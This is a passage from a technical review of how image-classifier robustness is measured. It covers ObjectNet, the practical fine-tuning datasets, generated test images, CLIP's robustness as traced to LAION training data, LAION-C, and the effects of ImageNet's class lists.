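Researchers can avoid using web images by commissioning photographs. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues described each object to a worker in a few words, without a picture, because an example would have steered people towards similar-looking objects. An animated box on the worker's phone then showed how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The researchers randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations.

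Barbu and colleagues collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. The photographs they removed included the 23% that showed an object on a screen. They told the checkers to be lenient so that difficult pictures would stay in.

On the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, all six networks tested, from AlexNet in 2012 to PNASNet in 2018, lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy, and networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate on ObjectNet. But six networks chosen as the best of their years are a weak test of whether the ImageNet ranking holds on ObjectNet, because their accuracies are mostly far apart.

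Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the unusual rooms, rotations and camera angles. For ResNet-152, they report that accuracy differs between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle. These figures are too high because they come from ranking the settings separately within each class and then averaging. A shared class has about 164 photographs, or about 41 per room. At ResNet-152's accuracy of 29%, even if the room had no effect, chance would put the best of four rooms more than ten points above the worst. The room may therefore matter much less than the reported 15 points.

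They also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the new photographs, a one-time exception to their rule against doing so. Its accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight images per class, and to 50% with 64. So some of the drop occurs because the model has not been adjusted to the new photographs, but a large part remains after retraining.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that ObjectNet tests finding an object together with recognising it. ImageNet's photographs usually show one object close up, while ObjectNet's often include other things. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 ObjectNet photographs whose classes are also in ImageNet, and gave the networks only the part inside the box.

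Accuracy was 10 to 15 points above the published figures and 20 to 30 points above Borji's own results on the full photographs. Those results were lower than the published ones, possibly because Borji did not use test-time augmentation, which combines a model's predictions on several altered copies of an image. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. Borji estimates that even a 30-point gain over the published results would leave accuracy at least 15 points below that on ImageNet.

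The size of this gain is surprising, because Barbu and colleagues had described their objects as centred and rarely hidden, with many uncluttered backgrounds. Removing clutter may not fully explain the gain, because cropping also makes the object larger. Borji noticed other problems, including wrong labels, objects hidden by the hand holding them, and easily confused classes such as bath towels and dishrags. Yet in a small trial by Barbu and colleagues, seven annotators named the objects with about 95% accuracy.

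ObjectNet kept the class list and the trained models the same, but it changed several things besides the source of the images. Workers posed the objects deliberately, used phone cameras, and knew the label before they took the picture. A second set of photos from the same homes, with the objects left as people normally keep them, would separate the effect of the source from that of the poses. ObjectNet has no such set, so its 40 to 45 point drop in accuracy reflects all these changes together.

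### Six practical datasets

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, looked for images that somebody had collected in order to solve a practical problem. They first checked the 12 datasets that earlier studies had used to see whether better ImageNet models also do better on other tasks. All 12 came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. The six they chose instead did not:

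- Caltech Camera Traps: 15 kinds of animal, photographed by automatic cameras
- APTOS: photographs of the retina, graded for diabetic eye disease
- Human Protein Atlas: microscope images, labelled with the proteins they show
- SIIM-ISIC: skin lesions, to be checked for melanoma
- Cassava: leaves that are healthy or have one of four diseases
- EuroSAT: satellite images of ten kinds of land

They fine-tuned 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, continuing each model's training separately on each dataset. The table shows five of the models. The datasets use different measures, but a perfect score is always 100. The slope is the gain in score for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy, fitted to the 14 models above 70%.

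| Dataset | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-tiny | EfficientNet B4 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, for comparison | 56.5 | 73.4 | 76.1 | 82.5 | 83.4 | – |
| Camera traps | 63.6 | 75.9 | 74.0 | 78.5 | 73.5 | 0.11 |
| Retinas | 88.4 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 0.01 |
| Proteins | 38.5 | 67.9 | 67.2 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 92.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 0.05 |
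| Cassava leaves | 82.6 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 0.02 |
| Satellite images | 97.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 0.00 |

Every other model in the table beats AlexNet on all six datasets. Among those models, higher ImageNet accuracy mostly doesn't bring higher scores on these datasets. VGG-16 scores higher than ResNet-50 on five of the six, though often by very little, and higher than EfficientNet B4 on four, despite being ten points behind it on ImageNet. However, ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer design, has the best score of all 19 models on camera traps, retinas and melanoma.

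The satellite images are probably too easy to separate good models, since most models exceed 99% on them, but the retina images are not. On the retinas, changes such as extra data, larger images and stronger augmentation raised scores by at least 3 points, while ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-50. The small number of classes does not explain the result either. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, but its images come from the web, and Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet in the same set-up.

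The slopes are imprecise. With 14 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the highest of the six is 0.44. Leaving out the weaker models also makes any correlation smaller. The partial agreement among the practical datasets is a better reason to take the reordering seriously. On every dataset except the satellite images, a model's average score on the other five helped predict its result even after Fang and colleagues controlled for its ImageNet accuracy, which should not happen if the new order were only noise.

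Fang and colleagues conjecture that a large enough model trained on web images can do well on any test set from the web, but may have learned little that helps with images of retinas. Their data cannot isolate the effect of the source, because the images, classes and labelling methods changed as well, and a microscope image differs from a Flickr photograph in far more than its origin. All six comparisons keep only one feature of ImageNet, which is that every model was trained on it before fine-tuning. The results therefore concern designs that start from ImageNet weights, and the models might rank differently again if each had trained from scratch.

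### Generated images

Image generators can produce any number of pictures that nobody has uploaded. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion, which turns a text prompt into a picture, to test more than 40 classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes. It covers eight shifts in style (such as cartoon, painting and tattoo) and six in weather or air conditions (such as snow, fog and sandstorm).

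For each class and shift, they trained a small set of extra weights that pushes the picture in the desired direction:

θ* = θ + s · θ_shift

Here θ stands for the generator's normal weights, θ_shift for the extra ones, and s for the severity. Raising s adds more snow to the same scene. A generator forms the layout of a picture first, so the extra weights stay off during the first quarter of the process, which keeps the object and its surroundings roughly in place. Each test image therefore has a matched unaltered version, as in ImageNet-C, but the changes are more realistic.

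The ranking of models depended on both the type of shift and its severity. With the painting style, for example, a standard vision transformer (ViT) did better than the other architectures at low severity and worse at high severity. For an overall score, Dünkel and colleagues used the relative error measure from ImageNet-C, on which AlexNet scores 1 and lower is better. ViT scored 0.93 and ResNet-152 scored 0.79. But DeiT-3, a vision transformer of the same size with a newer training recipe, scored 0.61, so differences in training recipe can easily be mistaken for differences between architectures.

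The new difficulty is that Stable Diffusion itself learned from captioned images on the web. Zeng and colleagues tested whether a generator passes on the distinguishing features of its training data by training a separate generator on each of YFCC, CC and DataComp. A network identified the right dataset for 77.6% of the generated images, almost as often as for real ones (82.0%). Most of what distinguishes the datasets, whether content or traces of resizing, therefore carries over to the generated images.

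CNS-Bench also depends on ImageNet directly. Plain Stable Diffusion pictures look different from ImageNet's, and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 recognised only 68% of them. Dünkel and colleagues therefore used ImageNet's images to learn a new prompt "word" for each class, which raised accuracy to 74%. This was sensible because they wanted to measure the effect of snow rather than of synthetic pictures in general, but by design it makes the test images look more like ImageNet's.

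Image generators sometimes produce a picture that no longer shows the right object, so researchers have to filter out the failures. A filter based on CLIP alone also removed 36% of the acceptable images, often the hard ones, which made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was. The filter that Dünkel and colleagues built from CLIP and DINOv2 removed 12% of the acceptable images. They acknowledge that biases in CLIP's training data remain, so a classifier's failure on a snowy picture may not be due to the snow.

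Of the three ways to avoid test images from the web, this one stays closest to ImageNet. CNS-Bench uses ImageNet's classes and images that imitate ImageNet's, and nearly all the classifiers tested were trained on ImageNet. When models change rank on CNS-Bench, the added style or weather is therefore a more likely cause than the move away from Flickr.

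## Web-scale training data that already contains the test material

ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave out drawings, so models trained on it have had little exposure to them. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, may have had many drawings in its training data. Researchers often test CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and other sets built for ImageNet models. A high score on these sets could mean that CLIP generalizes well to unfamiliar kinds of images, or just that its training data included many similar ones.

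CLIP can classify images without training on ImageNet. It turns the image and a sentence about each class ("a photo of a banjo") into lists of numbers, then picks the class whose list is closest to the image's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report the accuracy of two such models and an ordinary network. The last column below is for an open copy of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

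| Test set | ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | OpenAI's CLIP | CLIP trained on LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 77.2% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 65.6% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.6% | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 39.8% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 4.5% | 31.4% | 21.6% |
| ObjectNet | 36.6% | 44.1% | 43.9% |

ResNet-101 is about 14 points ahead on ordinary ImageNet photographs but behind on four of the five shifted sets. (ImageNet-A is biased against ResNet-101 because it consists of pictures that ResNet-50, a closely related model, misclassified.) We can learn little about the designs from this reversal because the models also differ in training data, which confounds the comparison.

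### Tracing CLIP's robustness to its training data

CLIP departs from ordinary ImageNet training in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of its robustness:

- the number of training images
- the kind of training images
- the use of captions in training
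- the use of text prompts at test time
- the contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart

They ruled out the number of images as an explanation because, in earlier work, training on random subsets of a dataset changed accuracy but not effective robustness (accuracy above the line fitted to ImageNet models).

To test whether training on captions makes models more robust, Fang et al. (2022) needed images with both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags. For 94% of the images, this text includes the name of the class. They then trained CLIP models on the images with this text, and ordinary classifiers on the same images with the usual labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both kinds of model had roughly the same accuracy under distribution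 shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the images that seem to make CLIP robust but leaving out most of the language. They used 15 million images from YFCC, the Flickr collection. A CLIP model trained on these images and their captions scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted test sets. For comparison, they took a network that had learned from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This classifier scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

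Changing the prompts produced no real gain in robustness across more than a hundred experiments, and contrastive training on ImageNet's own images produced little or none. By elimination, the main cause was the kind of training images.

Fang and colleagues describe CLIP's training images as more diverse, but they did not measure diversity. Their experiments can't show whether the robustness gain comes from varied images in general or from images that resemble the test sets. The YFCC images and the captioned ImageNet images all came from Flickr, yet the YFCC models were more robust, which suggests that the source website doesn't explain the difference.

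In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared more sources by training separate CLIP models on images from Flickr, Common Crawl (through LAION), Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and Conceptual Captions, which draws on unspecified web pages. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, the models from all six sources followed the same line.

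Models trained on a mix of YFCC and LAION images were less robust than models trained on 15 million images from the better source alone, and more robust than models trained on 15 million from the other. This was true whether the mix had 7.5 million images from each source or all 30 million images.

Two sources were not better than one, as they should have been if variety by itself made models robust. The results fit better with the narrower explanation that a source helps on a test set to the extent that it contains similar pictures. For instance, the Reddit images came from forums chosen because people mostly post photographs there, so they plausibly help more with ObjectNet's photographs of household objects than with sketches. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

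### Removing close matches from LAION

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this, first by looking for copies. They found near duplicates of 1,553 ImageNet-Sketch images (3.1% of the test set) in LAION-400M, but of only 18 (0.04%) in ImageNet's training set. LAION-400M also had near duplicates of 1.0% of the images in ImageNet-R and 0.24% or less of those in each of the other test sets.

Copies alone cannot explain much of CLIP's accuracy on the sketches. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a copy in LAION-400M, compared with 35% of those that had nothing similar there. Only 3.1% of the sketches had a copy, so even if the copies caused the full 34-point difference, they would add only about one point to the overall score.

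Training images that merely resemble test images matter more than copies do. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed duplicates within LAION-400M, which left about 200 million images, and then dropped the 100 million least similar to the six test sets. CLIP's average accuracy on those test sets stayed at 50.7%. The remaining images are not better training material for every task, because removing the pictures most similar to ImageNet's test sets sometimes raised accuracy on two sets of digit images.

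ImageNet also contains some pictures that resemble the test images, so a fair comparison does not require removing every similar picture from LAION. It requires making LAION no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the set of distances between the test images and their nearest training images the "similarity gap", and they equalised it as follows:

1. Take a test image, such as a sketch of a dog, and find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set. Suppose the similarity is 0.6.
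2. Delete every LAION image whose similarity to that sketch is above 0.6.
3. Repeat this for all 50,889 sketches.
4. Include ImageNet's own training images, with captions such as "a photo of a dog", so that the nearest remaining image to each sketch is exactly as close as it is in ImageNet.
5. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on the result.

In symbols, an image x leaves the training set if, for any test image t,

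s(t, x) > max s(t, z), with the maximum taken over all images z in ImageNet's training set

where s is the similarity of two images on CLIP's numerical representations. For ImageNet-Sketch, this rule removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplicated LAION plus ImageNet | – | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
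| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing close matches to the test images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score only about 14%, so CLIP's advantage shrank from about 36 points to about 31. Close matches therefore account for roughly 15% of the advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better.

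They point out a limit of the rule. It deletes sketches of dogs that resemble a test sketch of a dog but leaves many sketches of other animals and objects, so retraining still included plenty of sketches.

### Removing whole styles

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) removed these as well. An annotator sorted 19,000 LAION images into natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) and ambiguous cases, based mainly on whether an image kept fine texture or simplified or flattened it. The researchers trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and made them strict enough that about 98% of the images they selected for a category belonged there. The classifiers then extracted 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from deduplicated LAION.

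By the same strict standard, renditions made up at least 6.4% (about 12 million) of the images left after the 2023 removal of close matches to all six test sets, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on three sets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
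|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. When the researchers removed photographs and ambiguous pictures from the rendition test sets, the gap widened, with accuracy at 17.8% without renditions in training and 39.6% with them.

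The random sample also contains many ambiguous pictures, such as collages, which the natural set lacks. The last row shows that adding renditions alone restored the score, so the ambiguous pictures are not needed to explain the difference. However, the researchers did not control which objects appear in each set, so the renditions may show a different mix of classes from the photographs.

This changes the conclusion of the 2023 study. Close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches, but training pictures in the same style seem to explain most of it. Both can be true if a model that has seen sketches of cats and photographs of dogs can often recognise a sketch of a dog. CLIP's high score on ImageNet-Sketch is then poor evidence that it can handle a style it has never seen.

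The model trained only on natural images still classified 22.0% of the renditions correctly, and models trained on more natural images reached a given score with fewer renditions in their training data. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which makes it less likely that more natural images alone would close the gap.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also used controlled training sets, and found that CLIP must be trained on a variety of styles before it can generalise to a new one. But when the training data included a style and a class only separately, CLIP sometimes did worse on the combination than on a completely unseen style.

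The 2024 result does not explain CLIP's advantage on photographs. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION. Close matches do not explain it either, since removing them usually changed accuracy on these sets by less than 1% in relative terms. LAION may still contain many photographs with unusual angles or backgrounds, but these are much harder to define as a category and remove than drawings are.

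### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Another approach is to keep the training data and design a test that it is unlikely to cover. ImageNet-C is no longer such a test for web-trained models, because the web contains many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six artificial distortions for *LAION-C*, each at five intensities. They applied them to ImageNet validation images from 285 classes, which they grouped into 16 broad "superclasses" such as dog, boat and tool. Each superclass has 273 images.

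Nineteen students classified distorted images in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 categories, so guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. The CLIP model in the table is a large vision transformer trained on LAION and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. EVA-G is the most accurate of the models listed, and GPT-4o is OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2024.

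| Distortion | Average person | ResNet-50 | CLIP (ViT-H) | EVA-G | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic (small pictures of matching colour replace each tile) | 50.8% | 28.0% | 45.2% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Glitched (shifted strips and colours) | 71.0% | 20.8% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 65.1% |
| Vertical lines (short line segments replace the picture) | 43.6% | 18.8% | 51.2% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard (alternating light and dark squares) | 53.1% | 23.4% | 88.2% | 97.2% | 80.1% |
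| Geometric shapes (overlapping shapes cover the picture) | 34.3% | 21.2% | 64.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% |
| Stickers (patches of other pictures cover it) | 29.1% | 7.0% | 24.6% | 53.4% | 36.5% |
| Average | 47.0% | 19.9% | 57.3% | 67.5% | 54.1% |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 50.2%. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, but they came from different people, because each participant saw only two of the distortions. The CLIP model's scores of 64.4% for shapes and 24.6% for stickers are doubtful, because a breakdown by intensity in the same paper implies averages of about 12% and 45%.

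Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. First, they easily found LAION images with ImageNet-C's kinds of damage. Second, models do much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. Third, a standard measure of distance between image collections, computed on CLIP's representations, is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The second reason is the weakest, because a distortion can also be hard if it destroys information. To check this, they fine-tuned the CLIP model on 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its average accuracy rose to about 88%, so most of the information needed is still in the images.

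These scores suggest that large models have become more robust to distortions they have probably never seen. They don't show that web-scale data is the reason, because the large models also differ from ResNet-50 in size, design and training method. Two medium-sized vision transformers have almost the same accuracy on clean images (85.4% and 85.5%), but the one trained on LAION scored 36.4% on LAION-C, while the one trained on ImageNet's larger database of about 21,000 categories scored 47.1%. This is only weak evidence against web-scale data as the reason, because the two models also divide images into patches of different sizes.

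Models may recognise objects differently from people even when they are more accurate. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models which answer correctly use what remains of the background. Models and people also tended to fail on different pictures.

LAION-C ranks models somewhat differently from ImageNet-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both. But LAION-C consists of altered ImageNet validation images, which brings back a confound that web-collected test sets avoid.

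### How the ID test set can reverse the verdict

Overlap between training and test data also complicates measuring effective robustness. The usual method predicts a model's out-of-distribution accuracy from its ImageNet accuracy, but a CLIP model's training data does not come from the same distribution as the ImageNet test set.

Shi and colleagues found that the choice of in-distribution test set can change which models appear more robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the out-of-distribution test set. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when the in-distribution test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly did when it consisted of images from YFCC.

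A model can look robust because its in-distribution (ID) score comes from data it was not trained for. Suppose an ImageNet model and a YFCC model both score 50% on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet, the ImageNet model scores 62% and the YFCC model 57%, so the YFCC model looks more robust because it loses only 7 points instead of 12. But if the ID score comes from YFCC images, where the YFCC model scores 60% and the ImageNet model 45%, the ImageNet model looks more robust because it gains 5 points while the YFCC model loses 10.

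Shi and colleagues therefore use both ID test sets at once. With x as a model's accuracy on one of them and y as its accuracy on the other, the predicted OOD accuracy is

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

On the logit scale, the baseline is now a plane instead of a line. The weights w_x and w_y and the constant b come from a regression on many models.

LAION has captions but no class labels, so Shi and colleagues labelled an image only if its caption named exactly one ImageNet class. They held 50 images out of training for each class that had at least 100, which gave a test set of 20,400 images in 408 classes. They then trained models on ImageNet, on samples of up to 15 million LAION images, and on mixtures of the two. They fitted the baseline to all 107 models. The table shows the average effective robustness of the 14 models trained only on LAION, in percentage points.

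| OOD test set | With ImageNet as the only ID test set | With ImageNet and LAION test sets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The apparent advantage disappears on average, though a little remains on ObjectNet. For CLIP models trained on YFCC, average effective robustness falls from 2.59 to 0.77 points. The plane also fits far better than the line. On ImageNet-Sketch, it accounts for 94% of the variation between models (on the logit scale), compared with 28% for the line.

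A regression fitted to all the models will leave an average error near zero across them, so part of this result follows from the method. The average need not be near zero for the LAION models in particular, so that part of the result is informative. Models not used in the fit provide a stronger check. For downloaded CLIP models trained on the full LAION-400M, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 to 1.3 points, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

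### Whether matching on LAION accuracy removes the advantage

One objection to comparing models at equal accuracy on LAION images is that this accuracy is itself a result of training on LAION. If the question is whether LAION makes models robust, the comparison may remove the effect being studied.

The strength of this objection depends partly on how many drawings the LAION test set contains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) estimate that renditions make up 8% to 14% of the deduplicated LAION. If the share in the test set is similar, and training on renditions raises accuracy on them by about 20 points, overall LAION accuracy rises by only 2 or 3 points. Recognising drawings therefore adds little directly to a model's score on this test set.

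However, a regression can magnify a small difference. LAION accuracy also reflects everything else a model learns from LAION, so it largely indicates which dataset the model was trained on. The weight w_y can then absorb any other difference between the two groups, including the advantage on sketches.

The models trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION partly test whether LAION accuracy does more than separate the two groups. If it only separated them, a baseline fitted without the mixtures should predict the mixtures badly. The average error of that baseline on the mixtures was 2.6 points for ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 2.0 when the fit included them, and 2.9 points for ObjectNet, compared with 1.5. The relationship therefore mostly holds between the two extremes. But adding more LAION data to a mixture also adds more drawings, so comparing these models cannot separate the effect of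 general familiarity with LAION from that of familiarity with drawings.

The models from the 2024 study could separate them. The model trained on natural images and the one trained on a random sample of LAION differ in accuracy by less than a point on photographs but by almost 19 points on renditions. Their accuracies on a LAION test set would probably differ by much less than 19 points. If so, a plane with ordinary slopes could not fit both models, and the LAION model, which had seen renditions, would have clearly higher effective robustness even when measured against two ID test sets. This is a prediction, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues plotted effective robustness only against ImageNet accuracy.

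The objection is therefore partly right. An average of zero means that CLIP models do about as well on the shifted sets as one would expect from their accuracy on both kinds of training data, but LAION may still help with sketches.

### Two answers to different questions

The two 2023 studies seem to contradict each other. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP scored about 31 points higher than ImageNet models on sketches even after they removed close matches, while Shi and colleagues found no advantage on average. The table compares both with the 2024 study.

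| Study | What the researchers did | Question it answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023 | Removed close matches from LAION and retrained CLIP | Does CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models depend on close matches to the test images? | Only a small part of it |
| Shi and colleagues, 2023 | Kept LAION as it was and added a LAION test set to the baseline | Is CLIP more robust than its accuracy on both training distributions predicts? | No, on average |
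| Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2024 | Removed whole styles from LAION and retrained CLIP | Can CLIP handle drawings without having seen many? | Much less well |

With ImageNet as the only in-distribution test set, Shi and colleagues also found that models trained on LAION-400M were far ahead on sketches, by 38.9 points. That figure falls to −1.3 once the baseline includes accuracy on LAION. The two 2023 studies interpret the advantage differently. Mayilvahanan and colleagues first credited CLIP with better features in general, but their later study supports the view that much of the advantage comes from familiar styles.

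A CLIP model trained on LAION is the better choice for sorting drawings, whatever the reason for its accuracy on them. But showing that CLIP's training method produces robustness requires comparing it with another method on the same data. When Fang and colleagues did this, CLIP's robustness advantage disappeared.

A ranking of architectures that mixes CLIP models with ImageNet models also partly reflects differences in their training data. To tell which of two architectures is better, researchers have to train both on the same images and test them on images that are equally unfamiliar to both.

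### Models with undisclosed training data

Removing close matches, removing styles and building a matching ID test set all require access to the training data. OpenAI did not release the data for its original CLIP, and the data for many later models is also private. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not apply directly to such models.

Artificial distortions are the most practical alternative, and they allowed Li and colleagues to test GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on LAION-C. But the researchers measured how far LAION-C is from LAION, not from those two models' training data. LAION-C has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on it.

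Other recent tests focus on realistic conditions. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces DeepBench, in which a language model proposes image corruptions suited to a particular use. Robustness varied widely between models across six practical domains, which is useful to someone choosing a model for one of them. But Li and colleagues argue that LAION probably already contains every realistic corruption, so realistic tests are a poor way to find out how models trained on it handle something new.

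*OODBench* (2026) presents a mostly automatic way to build OOD tests for models that take both images and text, with questions that become progressively harder. But when the training data is secret, nobody can confirm that the images are OOD. A low score may mean that the images are unfamiliar or just that they are difficult, and a high score may reflect generalisation or familiarity. Photographs taken after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data, but similar photographs may have been.

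## Shared class lists

Apart from the six practical datasets, nearly all the test sets so far score models on ImageNet's 1,000 classes or a subset of them. Even when the photographs come from a new source, a model still has to tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, or a laptop from a notebook. A design that is good at these distinctions has an advantage on every test set that repeats them.

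### Dogs and the weight of each class

ImageNet divides some subjects into much finer classes than others, and dogs most finely of all. Russakovsky and colleagues give the usual figure of 120 dog breeds, while Salaudeen and Hardt write of 147 categories. The full class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* has 118 breeds, numbered consecutively from 151 (Chihuahua) to 268 (Mexican hairless). Adding the dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog gives 121, and adding every wolf, coyote and fox as well gives 129. The figure of 147 is therefore too high, unless it also counts broader WordNet categories such as "terrier".

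Every class has 50 validation images and therefore counts for 0.1% of the score. "iPod" counts as much as "banana", and the dog breeds together count for almost 12%. This can decide which of two models ranks first, as a made-up example shows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on dogs | 85% | 70% |
| Accuracy on everything else | 76% | 77.5% |
| Overall, with 12% dogs | 77.1% | 76.6% |
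| Overall, with 3% dogs | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| Overall, without dogs | 76% | 77.5% |

If w is the share of dogs, A's lead in percentage points is 15w − 1.5(1 − w), which is positive only when w is above 9.1%. The organisers added 90 breeds in 2012, so the previous year's list probably had about 28 of today's 118, or roughly 3%. In this example, B would have won in 2011 and A in 2012. (In reality, both models would also find dogs easier with fewer breeds to confuse.)

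A real reversal of this kind appears in comparisons between people and models. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) compared two large models on 1,000 images with the best human labeller from an earlier study, counting any valid label as correct.

| | Organisms | Objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B, a very large vision transformer | 97.4% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
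| Greedy Soups, a model made by averaging the weights of several | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Best human | 95.4% | 99.0% | 97.4% |

The scores imply that about 44% of the images showed organisms. If that share had been below about 31%, the human would have beaten ViT-3B, although the human's lead on objects is only about five images. Greedy Soups beats ViT-3B on both organisms and objects, so changing the weights of the two groups cannot reverse their order. Class weights matter most when competitors have different strengths, and these two models are much more like each other than like a person.

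### Comparing accuracy on shared classes

Some shifted test sets, such as ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, cover only part of the list. Before comparing accuracies, researchers therefore use class subsampling, which means keeping only the classes that appear in all the test sets involved. As Shi and colleagues point out, this is not random sampling, despite the name. For ObjectNet, the steps are:

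1. List the 113 shared classes.
2. Keep only ImageNet's validation images of those classes, which is 5,650 of the 50,000.
3. Decide what to do when a model answers with one of the other 887 classes. One can count the answer as wrong or take the model's highest-scoring shared class instead, but the rule must be the same for both test sets.
4. Compute both accuracies, and fit the baseline for effective robustness to these new ImageNet accuracies.

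Without these steps, a change of classes can be mistaken for an effect of the new images, and the measured drop in accuracy would be wrong. This is a risk with ImageNet-R, whose 200 classes are much easier than the full ImageNet list.

Mismatched class lists can also distort the ranking of models. Suppose models A and B both score exactly 40 points lower on ObjectNet's household objects than on ImageNet's images of the same classes. Suppose also that B leads by 1.5 points on ObjectNet, while A leads by half a point on the full ImageNet validation set. A researcher who compared those two results would report that the ranking had reversed, but B was already 1.5 points ahead on ImageNet's images of the shared classes.

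Taori and colleagues also merged classes for two test sets of video frames, which have only 30 and 24 broad categories. Matching the categories makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only to the categories that remain, so a stable ranking of models on 113 kinds of household object is little evidence about their ranking on animals.

### Classes that overlap

No class is an ancestor of another in WordNet, but some overlap. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov et al., 2024) identifies 151 problematic classes in 48 groups. Some are special cases of another class (an African elephant is also a "tusker"). Others are part of another class's object, as a "space bar" is part of a "computer keyboard", or usually appear with it, as "sea anemone" does with "anemone fish".

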